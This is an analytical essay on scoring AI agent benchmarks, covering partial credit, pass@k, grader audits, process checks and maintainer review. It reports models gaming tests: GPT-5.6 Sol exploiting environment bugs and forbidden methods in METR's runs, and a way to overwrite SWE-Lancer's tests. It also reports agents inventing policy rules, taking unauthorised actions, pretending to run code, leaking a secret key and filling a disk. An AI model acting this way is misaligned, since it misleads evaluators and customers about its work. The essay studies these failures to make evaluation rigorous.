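A partial score is easy to mistake for a completion rate. On OSWorld 2.0, Sai finished 28% of the tasks and earned an average of 73% credit per task, counting the tasks it left unfinished. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) nevertheless states that Sai could handle roughly three-quarters of the tasks without human help.

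The gap is large because missing one checkpoint out of 27 is enough to fail a task. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each checkpoint, its partial score would be 95%, but it would complete only 0.95²⁷ ≈ 25% of the tasks. Real checkpoints aren't independent, since an agent that misunderstands a task tends to fail several at once. Still, longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake. None of the models that *OSWorld 2.0* plots by task length completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

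The two scores can also rank agents differently. In the paper's own tests, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%), but Opus completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 13.0%, a difference of only five or six tasks. In a separate analysis of one run per task, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of the tasks and Opus on 31%, which suggests that GPT-5.5 earned its higher partial score by making some progress on more tasks. Sai and Muse Spark 1.3 show the same reversal in the table, although their developers tested them under different conditions.

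*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that extra computation raises partial credit rather than completion, but only some of its results support this. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had more room to reason, its partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5% while its completion rate fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task. In contrast, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about six times as much text as GPT-5.5 and scored 5 points higher on partial credit and nearly 8 points higher on completion. This second comparison involves two different models, so it can't isolate the effect of computation.

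Even two partial scores may not be comparable. Anthropic changed some tasks and some of the grading when it ran Fable 5.1. OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% for a test with simulated delays, and Steel.dev notes that the score covers only the tasks that work offline. LongHorizon-Harness gives its agent a command line, whereas most official baselines only click and type on the screen. Readers also have to check which score a website shows. Steel.dev ranks systems by partial score, while Epoch AI, a research organisation, charts full completion and leaves the partial score in a data file.

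Companies also advertise partial scores for other benchmarks. In November 2026, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a partial-credit measure of professional work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Astra's score covered 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

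### Whether to give partial credit

Partial credit is most useful when agents rarely finish their tasks. In one set of results in Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*, three configurations of Claude models each completed five tasks (4.6%) in OSWorld 2.0. All-or-nothing scoring would have rated them equal, but their partial scores were 20.3%, 20.0% and 14.2%, so one of them was clearly getting less done.

Partial scoring can also show developers what went wrong, which is more useful to them than a zero. Qin and colleagues describe a failed run in which the agent had to publish a software package. The agent met four of six requirements, including the package's name and version, but never built the distributable file or started the server.

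Qin and colleagues used their checklist to study "skills", written instructions that agents can consult during a task. In 879 pairs of runs, the agent failed both with and without the skill. With the skill, the score was more than 0.10 higher in 20.9% of these pairs and more than 0.10 lower in 18.7%. Qin and colleagues interpret these differences as effects of the skills that pass-or-fail scoring hides. Some of them probably are, but two runs without any skill would also differ. Since gains and losses were nearly balanced, it is unclear how much the skills themselves changed the scores.

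One objection to partial credit is that easy steps inflate the score. In the physics task with stepped credit, an agent that submits a valid file and guesses three values to within a factor of three earns 0.16 without getting anything right. Designers can give such steps little weight, or halve the credit for unfinished runs as Xu and colleagues do. They can also check what score an agent gets for doing nothing. Qin and colleagues graded four idle runs, and all scored 0. Giving an idle agent 0 is easy, though, so a better test would be to grade an agent that does only the obvious first steps.

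The weights are another weak point, since nothing in the task determines them. Menzo and colleagues gave 40% of the score in their main physics task to the predicted number of particle decays, and 15% to each of two boundaries calculated from it. They compared four coding agents with and without specialised physics tools, five runs each. The tools raised the average score of all four agents, even when all scored parts were weighted equally. But when only the two boundaries counted, GPT-5.6 did better without the tools (0.836 against 0.808). So whether the tools help that agent depends on what a physicist wants from the calculation. Menzo and colleagues keep the score for each part, so anyone who disagrees with their weights can apply others without rerunning the agents. More benchmarks should do this, because otherwise the choice of weights is hidden and readers can't test it.

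The strongest objection to partial credit is that half-done work may be worth nothing, or do harm. A rule that gave credit for Rossi's keyboard exchange would have rewarded the step that put the thermostat out of reach. In OSWorld 2.0, an agent can successfully upload a project but leak a secret access key in the process. A score based on completed steps would count the upload but not the leak unless the rubric included a check for it. In another task, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 MB of free space, downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway and filled the disk.

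Designers can respond by giving an automatic zero for some errors. IBTimes UK reports that on one legal benchmark, a document with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure. *OSWorld 2.0* instead reports harmful side effects separately for some of its tasks. An automatic zero suits work that someone will use without checking it. If a person will finish the job, partial progress can save time, but the share of checkpoints passed doesn't measure how much. Finding one wrong figure in a nearly complete expense claim may take longer than filling in the missing half of another.

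Partial credit is a reasonable way to track how agents are improving, but it poorly measures how much work they can take over. A customer who wants finished work needs to know the completion rate.

### One success in several runs, or success every time

All these rules score a single run. Evaluators who repeat each task usually summarise the results in one of two ways. Success in at least one of *k* runs, written pass@k, measures what an agent can do given several tries. Success in all *k* runs, written pass^k, measures whether a user can depend on it. If an agent has a probability *p* of passing a task, and its runs are independent, then

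pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and pass^k = *p*^*k*

An agent that passes each run with probability *p* = 0.6 has a 93.6% chance of passing at least once in three runs and a 21.6% chance of passing all three.

Nobody knows *p* exactly, so evaluators run the task *n* times, count the *s* successes and ask what a random choice of *k* of those runs would contain. Menzo and colleagues give the formulas, in which C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*:

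pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), and pass^k ≈ C(*s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

For 6 successes in 10 runs and *k* = 3, this gives 1 − 4/120 = 96.7% and 20/120 = 16.7%. These differ from the figures above because 0.6 is now only an estimate of *p*, and putting an estimate into the simpler formulas gives answers that are wrong on average. The counting method avoids this error.

Evaluators have to calculate either measure for each task and then average over the tasks. Suppose an agent always passes half of its tasks and passes the other half 20% of the time. Its average success rate is 60%. Over eight runs, it passes every time on about 50% of the tasks, but putting the average into the formula would give 0.6⁸ ≈ 1.7% and make the agent look far less consistent than it is.

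For partial scores, Menzo and colleagues replace pass@k with the expected best score among *k* runs, and pass^k with the expected worst.

One pass in several tries is enough when a reliable check, such as a good set of tests for a program, can pick out the successful run. It means little when nobody can tell which attempt worked, or when each attempt sends an email or spends money. Allowing more tries also gives a faulty grader more chances to pass a failed run. If a grader wrongly passes 5% of failed runs, an agent that fails ten times has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one pass.

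OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a financial-analysis benchmark correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK. This standard is stricter than scoring a single attempt, so Astra's average accuracy could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the remaining questions, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. A competitor with an average accuracy of 80% could therefore be more or less accurate than Astra.

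Developers also report OSWorld 2.0 scores in different ways. Steel.dev lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 69.2%, the best of three runs, and Claude Opus 5 at 70.6%, Anthropic's own average over five runs. Taking the best run favours Google's model, although the two companies also used different sets of tasks.

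## Audits of automatic checks and runs that pass by breaking the rules

A faulty check can distort both completion rates and partial scores. Auditors look for faults by testing a benchmark with runs whose correct verdict they already know. The simplest test uses an agent that does nothing, which should fail any task that requires action. Auditors can also submit a correct solution. If it fails, the check is too strict or the task is impossible. Deliberately bad submissions, such as an answer that lists every possibility, expose checks that are too lenient.

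People find some faults only by reading the test code or re-grading runs by hand. Both are slow, so auditors often start with odd patterns in the results. A seemingly easy task that agents keep failing may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on the hardest tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut. An audit can prove that a fault exists, but an audit that finds none may have looked for the wrong ones.

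### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combined these methods into a checklist built on two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability that the designers want to test. A benchmark that leaves its answer key where agents can read it fails this condition. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. A benchmark lacks outcome validity if its tests check so little that a wrong program passes.

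They started from 17 agent benchmarks that major AI developers used or that had won academic awards, and assessed ten with public code. The checklist has ten items on task validity, thirteen on reporting, and a set on outcome validity that varies with the method of grading. A benchmark's score is the percentage of applicable items that it satisfies. The project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, lists the results, rounded here to whole numbers:

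| Benchmark | What agents do | Outcome validity | Task validity | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | 100 | 90 | 92 |
| Cybench | Hacking exercises | 100 | 100 | 69 |
| GAIA | General research questions | 100 | 60 | 54 |
| τ-bench | Customer service | 50 | 100 | 46 |
| OSWorld | Desktop computer tasks | 67 | 80 | 46 |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming jobs | 50 | 80 | 54 |
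| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 50 | 100 | 31 |
| BIRD | Database queries | 50 | 60 | 46 |
| WebArena | Tasks on websites | 50 | 40 | 46 |
| KernelBench | Programs for graphics chips | 0 | 80 | 54 |

Seven of the ten benchmarks fall short on outcome validity, seven on task validity and all ten on reporting. These counts don't distinguish minor flaws from serious ones. MLE-bench is among the seven that fall short on task validity because its instructions don't state the versions of Python and other tools, which is much less serious than leaving the tests open to tampering. The two kinds of validity are also hard to separate in practice. τ-bench gets the full score for task validity, although Zhu and colleagues use it in their text as an example of a benchmark that lacks task validity.

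Some of τ-bench's customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct end state is then an unchanged database, so an agent that returns an empty reply passes. Such tasks make up 38% of the airline section but only 6% of the retail section, so the 38% that Zhu and colleagues give for τ-bench in their introduction applies only to the airline section. A GPT-4o agent scored 35% on that section, less than the empty-reply agent, so it failed some requests it only had to refuse. An agent that copies the entire database into the chat scores slightly higher than the empty-reply agent, with 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail, because a few tasks require only that certain text appear in the agent's messages.

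These faults let a useless agent score 38% and 40%. Zhu and colleagues say that the faults overestimate performance by those amounts. But the figures don't measure how much a real agent's score is inflated, because an agent that looks up the ticket, reads the policy and correctly refuses earns the same points legitimately.

Agents in the SWE-Lancer benchmark could overwrite the files that held its tests, so an agent could replace them with a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work. This finding doesn't show that any published score was obtained this way.

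KernelBench asks for fast kernels, which are programs for graphics chips, and compares their output with that of a reference program on random inputs. The inputs vary in their values but not in their shape or layout in memory, so a kernel that fails on other layouts can pass. In some tasks, the correct output is the same for all the values tested. For example, one task computes *x* − 2 and replaces negative results with 0. If every *x* lies between 0 and 1, the correct output is always 0, so a kernel that ignores its input and returns 0 passes.

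Zhu and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to look for flaws in a sample of kernels and write extra tests, which they checked by hand. They ran these tests on all the kernels from an earlier project and found that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points. This figure comes from one project's kernels and could be too low, since the extra tests catch only flaws that o3-mini identified.

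WebArena's scores were 1.4% to 5.2% too high. Its model judge accepts an empty reply where the right answer is "N/A", and can miss arithmetic errors. In one task, the agent had to work out how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. It answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive. The judge passed this, although the correct total was 63 minutes, not 53.

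Faulty checks can also make agents look worse than they are. Many of OSWorld's graders check for specific elements on live web pages, and changes to those pages had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section. Zhu and colleagues report that this lowered the score of one agent, UI-TARS, by 28 percentage points. The 13 broken tasks make up 28% of the section, so this figure is correct only if UI-TARS actually completed all of them.

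Zhu and colleagues document repairs to CVE-Bench, which isn't among the ten benchmarks. It tests whether agents can exploit real weaknesses in web applications. One check searched the database's log for a certain command without confirming that the command had run, which inflated scores by 32.5%. Agents could also reach another target through a shortcut, and closing it cut their success rate by 10%. The 33-percentage-point reduction they report for CVE-Bench seems to come from the first repair alone. For the other benchmarks, a score means little unless the evaluator states which version of the tasks and grader produced it.

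Audits can contain errors too. Zhu and colleagues criticise WebArena in their main text for using a model judge without validating it, but in their appendix they credit the benchmark with validating it. In their introduction, they say that inadequate tests put 24% of the top 50 places on SWE-bench Verified's leaderboard in the wrong order. In their appendix, they give 40.9% for Verified and attribute the 24% to a different version of the benchmark.

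### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a bug report and the code from before the fix, then grades the agent's change with tests the agent can't see. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others check that the rest of the program still works.

Such tests can be too lenient. One task was to fix how seaborn, a Python charting library, handles missing values when fitting a curve to pairs of numbers. The test only checks pairs with both numbers missing. An agent's patch dropped missing values from each column separately and passed, but it fails with an error when only one number of a pair is missing.

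OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an audit for tests that are too strict. OpenAI had already tried to remove such tests in 2024, when three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. From those 500, OpenAI audited 138 that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that reject working solutions.

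This rate likely overstates the share for the whole benchmark, because the audit sampled problems that a model often fails, and tests that reject working solutions cause such failures. The rate amounts to about 82 problems. If the 362 problems outside the sample were all sound, the rate for the full set of 500 would be 16.4%, the lowest rate consistent with the audit. The sample also leaves out most tests that are too lenient, because those make a problem look solved.

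OpenAI also found that the frontier models it tested could reproduce original human-written fixes, which suggests that some of the problems were in their training data. This makes strict tests even more misleading, because a model that reproduces the original fix will use the function names the tests expect, while one that writes its own solution may fail.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes an automated review that flagged likely faults by examining the tasks, the models' attempts and the records of their failures. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The audit covered the whole public set, so this figure estimates the overall rate. A model that scored 80.3% must have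 passed at least a third of the broken tasks, so "broken" can't mean that honest agents always fail them. Some of their tests may be too lenient, or models may have guessed or remembered details that the instructions leave out.

In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a page on the forum LessWrong, someone separately reports auditing the whole set and finding 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Some tests in the set require a class to have the exact name the original programmer chose. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI explains that the projects wrote these tests to verify one specific change and never intended them as general requirements. OpenAI did not name a new replacement for the set. None of these audits examines whether a project's maintainers would merge the passing patches, which only human reviewers can decide.

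### Correcting a score for known errors

Once an audit has found an error rate, it is tempting to correct the published scores. Zhu and colleagues try this for BIRD, in which agents translate questions into database queries. An earlier check had found that 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. If *s* is the reported score and *e* the error rate, they estimate the true success rate as

*s*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *s*)*e*

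The first term counts correct passes, and the second counts failures that should have been passes. The formula lowers the leading agent's score from the reported 74.9% to 69.1%. After allowing for chance, they conclude that this agent's true rank could be anywhere from first to thirteenth.

The formula assumes that passes and failures are equally likely to be wrong. Suppose instead that the grader is equally likely to misjudge a correct answer and an incorrect one. The true rate *p* then satisfies *s* = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*, which gives

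*p* = (*s* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*) = (0.749 − 0.1165) / 0.767 ≈ 82.5%

The same error rate could mean that the reported score is six points too high or almost eight points too low. Readers can use an audit to correct a score only if it reports false positives and false negatives separately.

Other errors enter before the grader sees the run. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, divides an evaluation into three layers, namely the tasks, the simulated user and the judgement, and proposes that the validity of the whole is at most the product of the three. If 30% of the signal is lost in the tasks, 20% in the simulation and 25% in the judgement, what remains is

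0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42%

Caban rightly calls this model a heuristic and not a proved theorem. If the three losses are the shares of runs that go wrong at each layer, and they are independent, 42% of runs get through all three layers without error. If the same difficult runs go wrong at every layer, as many as 70% could, and if no run goes wrong twice, only 25% would. Errors can also cancel in the final score, as when false positives offset false negatives.

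The model is still a useful reminder that an exact grader can't make up for a bad simulation. In experiments that Caban cites, the success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks varied by up to 9 points depending on which language model played the customer. He also couldn't quantify the judgement layer for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examined. Most of them score with a single fixed rule, so there is no second grader to compare it with.

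### Passes by disallowed means

Even a sound test can pass a run that shouldn't count. The research organisation METR tests what new models can do, and its main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time that a skilled person needs. METR runs the model on tasks of many lengths and fits a falling curve to the results. If the chance of success on a task of *t* hours is

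1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

then *h* is the time horizon, because the chance is one half when *t* = *h*, and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls.

In June 2026, METR reported on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, the model had raised its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task ruled out. METR calls both cheating, and it detected more of it than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. The time horizon depended mostly on how METR treated those runs:

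| Treatment of the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

Discarding the suspect runs left METR with no data for several long tasks. Those tasks are the most informative about where the curve falls to one half, since a capable model passes most short tasks. In an invented example, a model passes 90% of one-hour tasks and 75% of eight-hour tasks without cheating, and cheats on every longer task. If the evaluator discards the cheating runs, the evaluator has no data beyond eight hours, and fitting the formula to the two remaining points gives a time horizon of 64 hours. If the model had passed 70% of the eight-hour tasks, the estimate would be about 30 hours, and at 80% it would be 280 hours, roughly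 nine times as long.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is the right rule for a customer who wants to know what work the model will do properly, but it can understate the model's abilities, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting these runs as successes can overstate the model's abilities, because finding a bug in a test takes different skills from completing the task. Understating them is the more worrying mistake for an evaluator concerned with dangerous capabilities.

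METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of others based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions. The results cover one model on one set of tasks, and METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The case shows that how cheating runs are counted can affect a score more than anything else, but other models may cheat too rarely for it to matter.

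A model that finds the answer during a run may produce the same final message as one that works it out, so the message alone may not reveal cheating. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, separate the two by experiment. They run the same questions with only the permitted information, with the correct answer planted where the agent can find it, and with a wrong answer planted in the same way. If the agent gained only from having an extra source to read, both planted answers would help equally. In their basic set-up, agents scored between 19.1 and 25.9 points higher with the correct answer planted than with the wrong one, so success depended on which answer was planted. This comparison measures how much agents rely on leaked answers overall, but an evaluator can't use it to determine whether a particular recorded run relied on one.

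### Re-grading recorded passes

Evaluators can re-examine the evidence that the harness saved from a run. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) applies four checks to a finished run without changing its original score.

The audit first reruns the benchmark's grader on the saved output to see whether it reproduces the score. It then traces where each value in a correct answer came from. A value that appears in a command's output counts as computed, while one that the agent typed in without calculating it is suspicious. If the evidence is unclear, a model judge votes three times, and the run counts as clean unless a majority of the votes go against it.

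Next, they compare the agent's final claim with the re-graded result rather than the recorded score, because a faulty grader may have given a zero to an agent that truthfully reports success. Finally, they run the task five times and check whether the results stay in the same band of pass, partial or fail.

Sediqin and colleagues tested five agent configurations on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Of 84 recorded passes, only 19 (22.6%) cleared all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, 42.2% of 180 passes cleared all four. Some passes on Agents' Last Exam scored zero when the benchmark's own grader ran again on the saved output, a clear sign of a grading error.

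The audit rejected more than three-quarters of the passes on Agents' Last Exam, but some of those passes may have been genuine. A pass also fails the first check if nobody can rerun its grader offline, and it fails the last if the agent succeeds in only some of the five repeats, even when the recorded success was genuine. This instability was the main reason for rejection on Terminal-Bench. It is a good reason to distrust the agent, but weak evidence that the recorded result was wrong. The tracing can also err in the agent's favour, because a number the agent made up looks computed if a script prints it.

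### Corrupt success

An agent can also get its result through real work while breaking the customer's rules. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for such corrupt successes on τ-bench in *Beyond Task Completion*. They ran three models four times on each task and had GPT-5 judge the trajectories.

A run originally graded as a success kept that grade only if it met six conditions. The agent had to follow the policy, respect the customer's stated wishes and answer every direct question. Its statements about the policy, about the data and about its own actions also had to be true. Each condition scores 1 or 0, and the gated score is the original score multiplied by all six, so a single violation turns a success into a failure.

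| Agent | Section | Reported success | After the gate | Share of successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The gate also changes the ranking. Mistral-Large-3 has a higher reported retail score than Kimi-K2-Thinking but a lower one after the gate is applied. The share of retail tasks that GPT-5 passes in all four runs drops from 58% to 24%, and the shares for the other two models drop to 4% or less.

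The range from 27% to 78% includes successes in which the agent broke a rule without taking a forbidden action. In the airline section, forbidden actions made up only 35% of GPT-5's violations, 30% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's and 24% of Mistral-Large-3's. Most of the others were false statements to the customer, such as an invented rule or a miscalculated refund. These can do harm, but a company might handle them differently from an unauthorised refund.

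Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had rejected and agreed with about 94% to 95% of the rejections. Some of the judge's errors were over wording, such as "forfeited" in place of "non-refundable". The review covered only successes that the judge had flagged, so it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. This matters when comparing models, because GPT-5 was both the judge and the agent with the fewest recorded violations, and the review would not have detected any leniency towards its own runs.

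*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports an even higher rate on τ²-Bench, where its tool, AgentPex, found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs (83%) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored perfectly. Some of these runs skipped a required tool but still reached the correct end state. The model is old, and the rate depends on how many rules AgentPex checks and how minor a violation it counts. Both studies found that a correct database is weak evidence that the agent followed its instructions, but their percentages aren't comparable.

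### Whether to grade the procedure

In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should always grade the process in critical fields such as medicine and finance. An agent that reaches the right answer from an outdated source, or by claiming to use a tool it never called, may fail on the next task, and nobody can then trace the failure to a step. They propose a checklist of required steps for each task. A model judge reads the full trajectory and marks each step yes or no.

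One of their tasks gives a remark that the racing driver Kimi Räikkönen made over the radio in 2012. The agent has to find the next race and add up the points that drivers older than 28 scored there. The checklist has twelve items, including searching for the race calendar and using code for the final sum. The three agents' results show how far process and outcome can diverge:

| Agent | Weighted compliance score | Answer |
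|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 97 | Wrong |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | Right |
| o3-mini | 25 | Wrong |

GPT-4.1-mini followed the steps almost perfectly but then misjudged which drivers counted. GPT-4.1 found all the right facts but lost 16 points for adding five numbers without running code. The checklist is useful for diagnosing o3-mini's failure, because it shows that the agent never looked at the calendar, picked the wrong race and only pretended to run code. Gritta and colleagues tested 20 tasks, which is enough to show that such scoring is feasible but too few to show that agents that follow the steps fail less often later, the main reason to want the score.

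GPT-4.1's lost points illustrate Anthropic's objection that strict procedural checks can punish valid solutions. Gritta and colleagues accept that checklists should leave room for different approaches and call this a tricky balance. Cao and colleagues found the same problem in τ-bench itself, where some tasks leave out legitimate alternatives. An agent can then fail the database comparison for a change that is valid under the benchmark's written criteria.

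The objection is much stronger against steps that a designer merely expected than against rules that the agent was given. If a shop requires confirmation before a refund, confirming is part of the job, and an agent that skips it has done the job badly even if the customer would have agreed. No such requirement covers the order in which an agent looks things up. Graders should therefore take their procedural checks from the written instructions. They should also report violations separately from the outcome, because a single pass-or-fail gate gives the same zero for a loosely worded sentence about fees as for an unauthorised payment. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest weighting violations by the risk they create. They also point out that in fields where experts follow unwritten norms, a grader has no text to check the agent against.

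## Automatic grades compared with human reviewers

Human reviewers can reject a patch, or proposed change to a program, even if it passes every test. In open-source projects, maintainers review each patch and decide whether to merge it into the code. They look for documentation, new tests and a style that other programmers can follow, as well as code that works. METR has twice measured how often agents' patches that pass automatic tests would also pass this kind of review.

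### Patches that pass their tests

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, tested an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large projects, a JavaScript library and a Python testing tool. Each task had taken maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The automatic check used the original programmer's tests, which the agent couldn't see. The agent passed 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the original fix online.

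METR's staff then took one run from each of 15 tasks and judged whether the project could merge the patch without much further work. None of the 15 was ready. Four of them had passed the tests, and those four had many of the same faults as the rest:

| Fault | Patches that failed the tests | Patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or missing | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few new tests | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
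| Poor or missing documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other problems with code quality | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in half. Its code did the same job as the human version, but it was longer, ignored a helper function that the project already had, and lacked adequate tests or documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems. The average estimate was 26 minutes for the four patches that passed, about a third of the time the original programmers had needed for the whole job, and 42 minutes for all 15 patches. These are rough guesses by people who hadn't written the original patches.

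The result of zero out of 15 is less damning than it sounds, because 11 of the patches had already failed the tests. Only the other four can show whether passing patches are ready to merge. If half of all passing patches were ready, a sample of four would contain no ready patches about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Both projects also have unusually high standards, and plenty of useful software has thin documentation.

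### Maintainers as graders

For the second study, published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models on 95 tasks and decided whether they would merge each one. METR did not tell them which patches came from agents, though they may have guessed from the style. It also told them to ignore missing tests, a fault that all four passing patches had in the earlier study. The fixes were also smaller, with the average human fix changing about 17 lines, compared with over 500 in the earlier study.

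The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this rate as a measure of how strict or erratic the reviewers were, and corrects the agents' scores for it.

The correction takes the share of tasks on which a model's patch passes the tests and the maintainer accepts it, and divides that by the 68% acceptance rate for human patches. A model with a share of 34% would score 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%, meaning it does half as well as the human patches did with the same reviewers. The test-based score needs no correction because every human patch passes the tests. If 70% of this model's patches had passed the tests, the gap between the two scores would be 70 − 34 = 36 points before the correction and 70 − 50 = 20 points after it.

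The gap averaged 34.9 points across the five models before the correction and 24.2 after it. These figures imply that about 58% of the agents' patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the correction.

### Whether the correction is fair

Dividing by 0.68 is right only if reviewers make one kind of mistake. Suppose they accept a good patch with probability *a* and a bad one with probability *b*. If a share *q* of the patches is good, the share they accept is

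*r* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*, which gives *q* = (*r* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

METR's correction assumes that maintainers accept 68% of good patches (*a* = 0.68) and no bad ones (*b* = 0). Maintainers accepted roughly 39% of the agents' patches that had passed the tests, so the correction implies that 0.39 / 0.68 ≈ 57% of those patches were good. The correction overstates this share if maintainers sometimes accept bad patches. If they accept one bad patch in ten (*b* = 0.1), for example, the share falls to (0.39 − 0.1) / (0.68 − 0.1) = 50%.

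Other problems could make the agents' corrected scores too low. If the maintainers rejected old human patches because standards have risen, and not by chance, the higher standards would probably cause more rejections among weaker patches than among strong ones, and dividing by 0.68 would correct too little. Human programmers could also revise their patches in response to comments before the projects merged them, while the agents had one attempt. Maintainers might also have accepted a human patch more readily because they recognised it as a fix the project already contained.

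The 68% acceptance rate for human patches is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 80%, which gives a corrected gap of 16 to 29 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. But the gap would disappear only if maintainers had accepted just 39% of the human patches, far below the actual rate. On these projects, the tests clearly passed work that maintainers would have sent back, though the exact figure of 24.2 points deserves little weight.

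METR could also have overstated the gap because, to save time, it counted nearly all patches that failed the tests as rejected without showing them to a maintainer. A check of 31 failed patches on 27 tasks found one task where the tests had rejected valid work, and adjusting for that rate hardly changed the results. But the 31 patches weren't a random sample, and OpenAI's audit found tests that reject working solutions in at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so maintainers might have merged more of the failed patches than the check suggests.

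The gap also varied by project. It was 18.3 points on scikit-learn, 23.3 on Sphinx and 43.1 on pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so it is impossible to tell whether pytest has higher standards or this reviewer was stricter than the others.

### Why maintainers said no

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the reported bug or broke other code, so the tests had missed real faults. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had only a few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone. GPT-5 was weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

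A yes-or-no decision doesn't record that kind of progress, and maintainers rated many of the rejected patches as close to mergeable. When METR instead counted every patch that a maintainer rated as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, the uncorrected gap shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points.

METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't meet the maintainers' standards. The agents got no feedback, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several generations of models have since overtaken. It's also unclear whether the gap is widening. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When the analysis includes only models that led the field when they were released, the difference drops to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence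 of a trend.

METR's time horizon estimates also depend on the grader. On these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both figures are uncertain because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

### Office work and freelance projects

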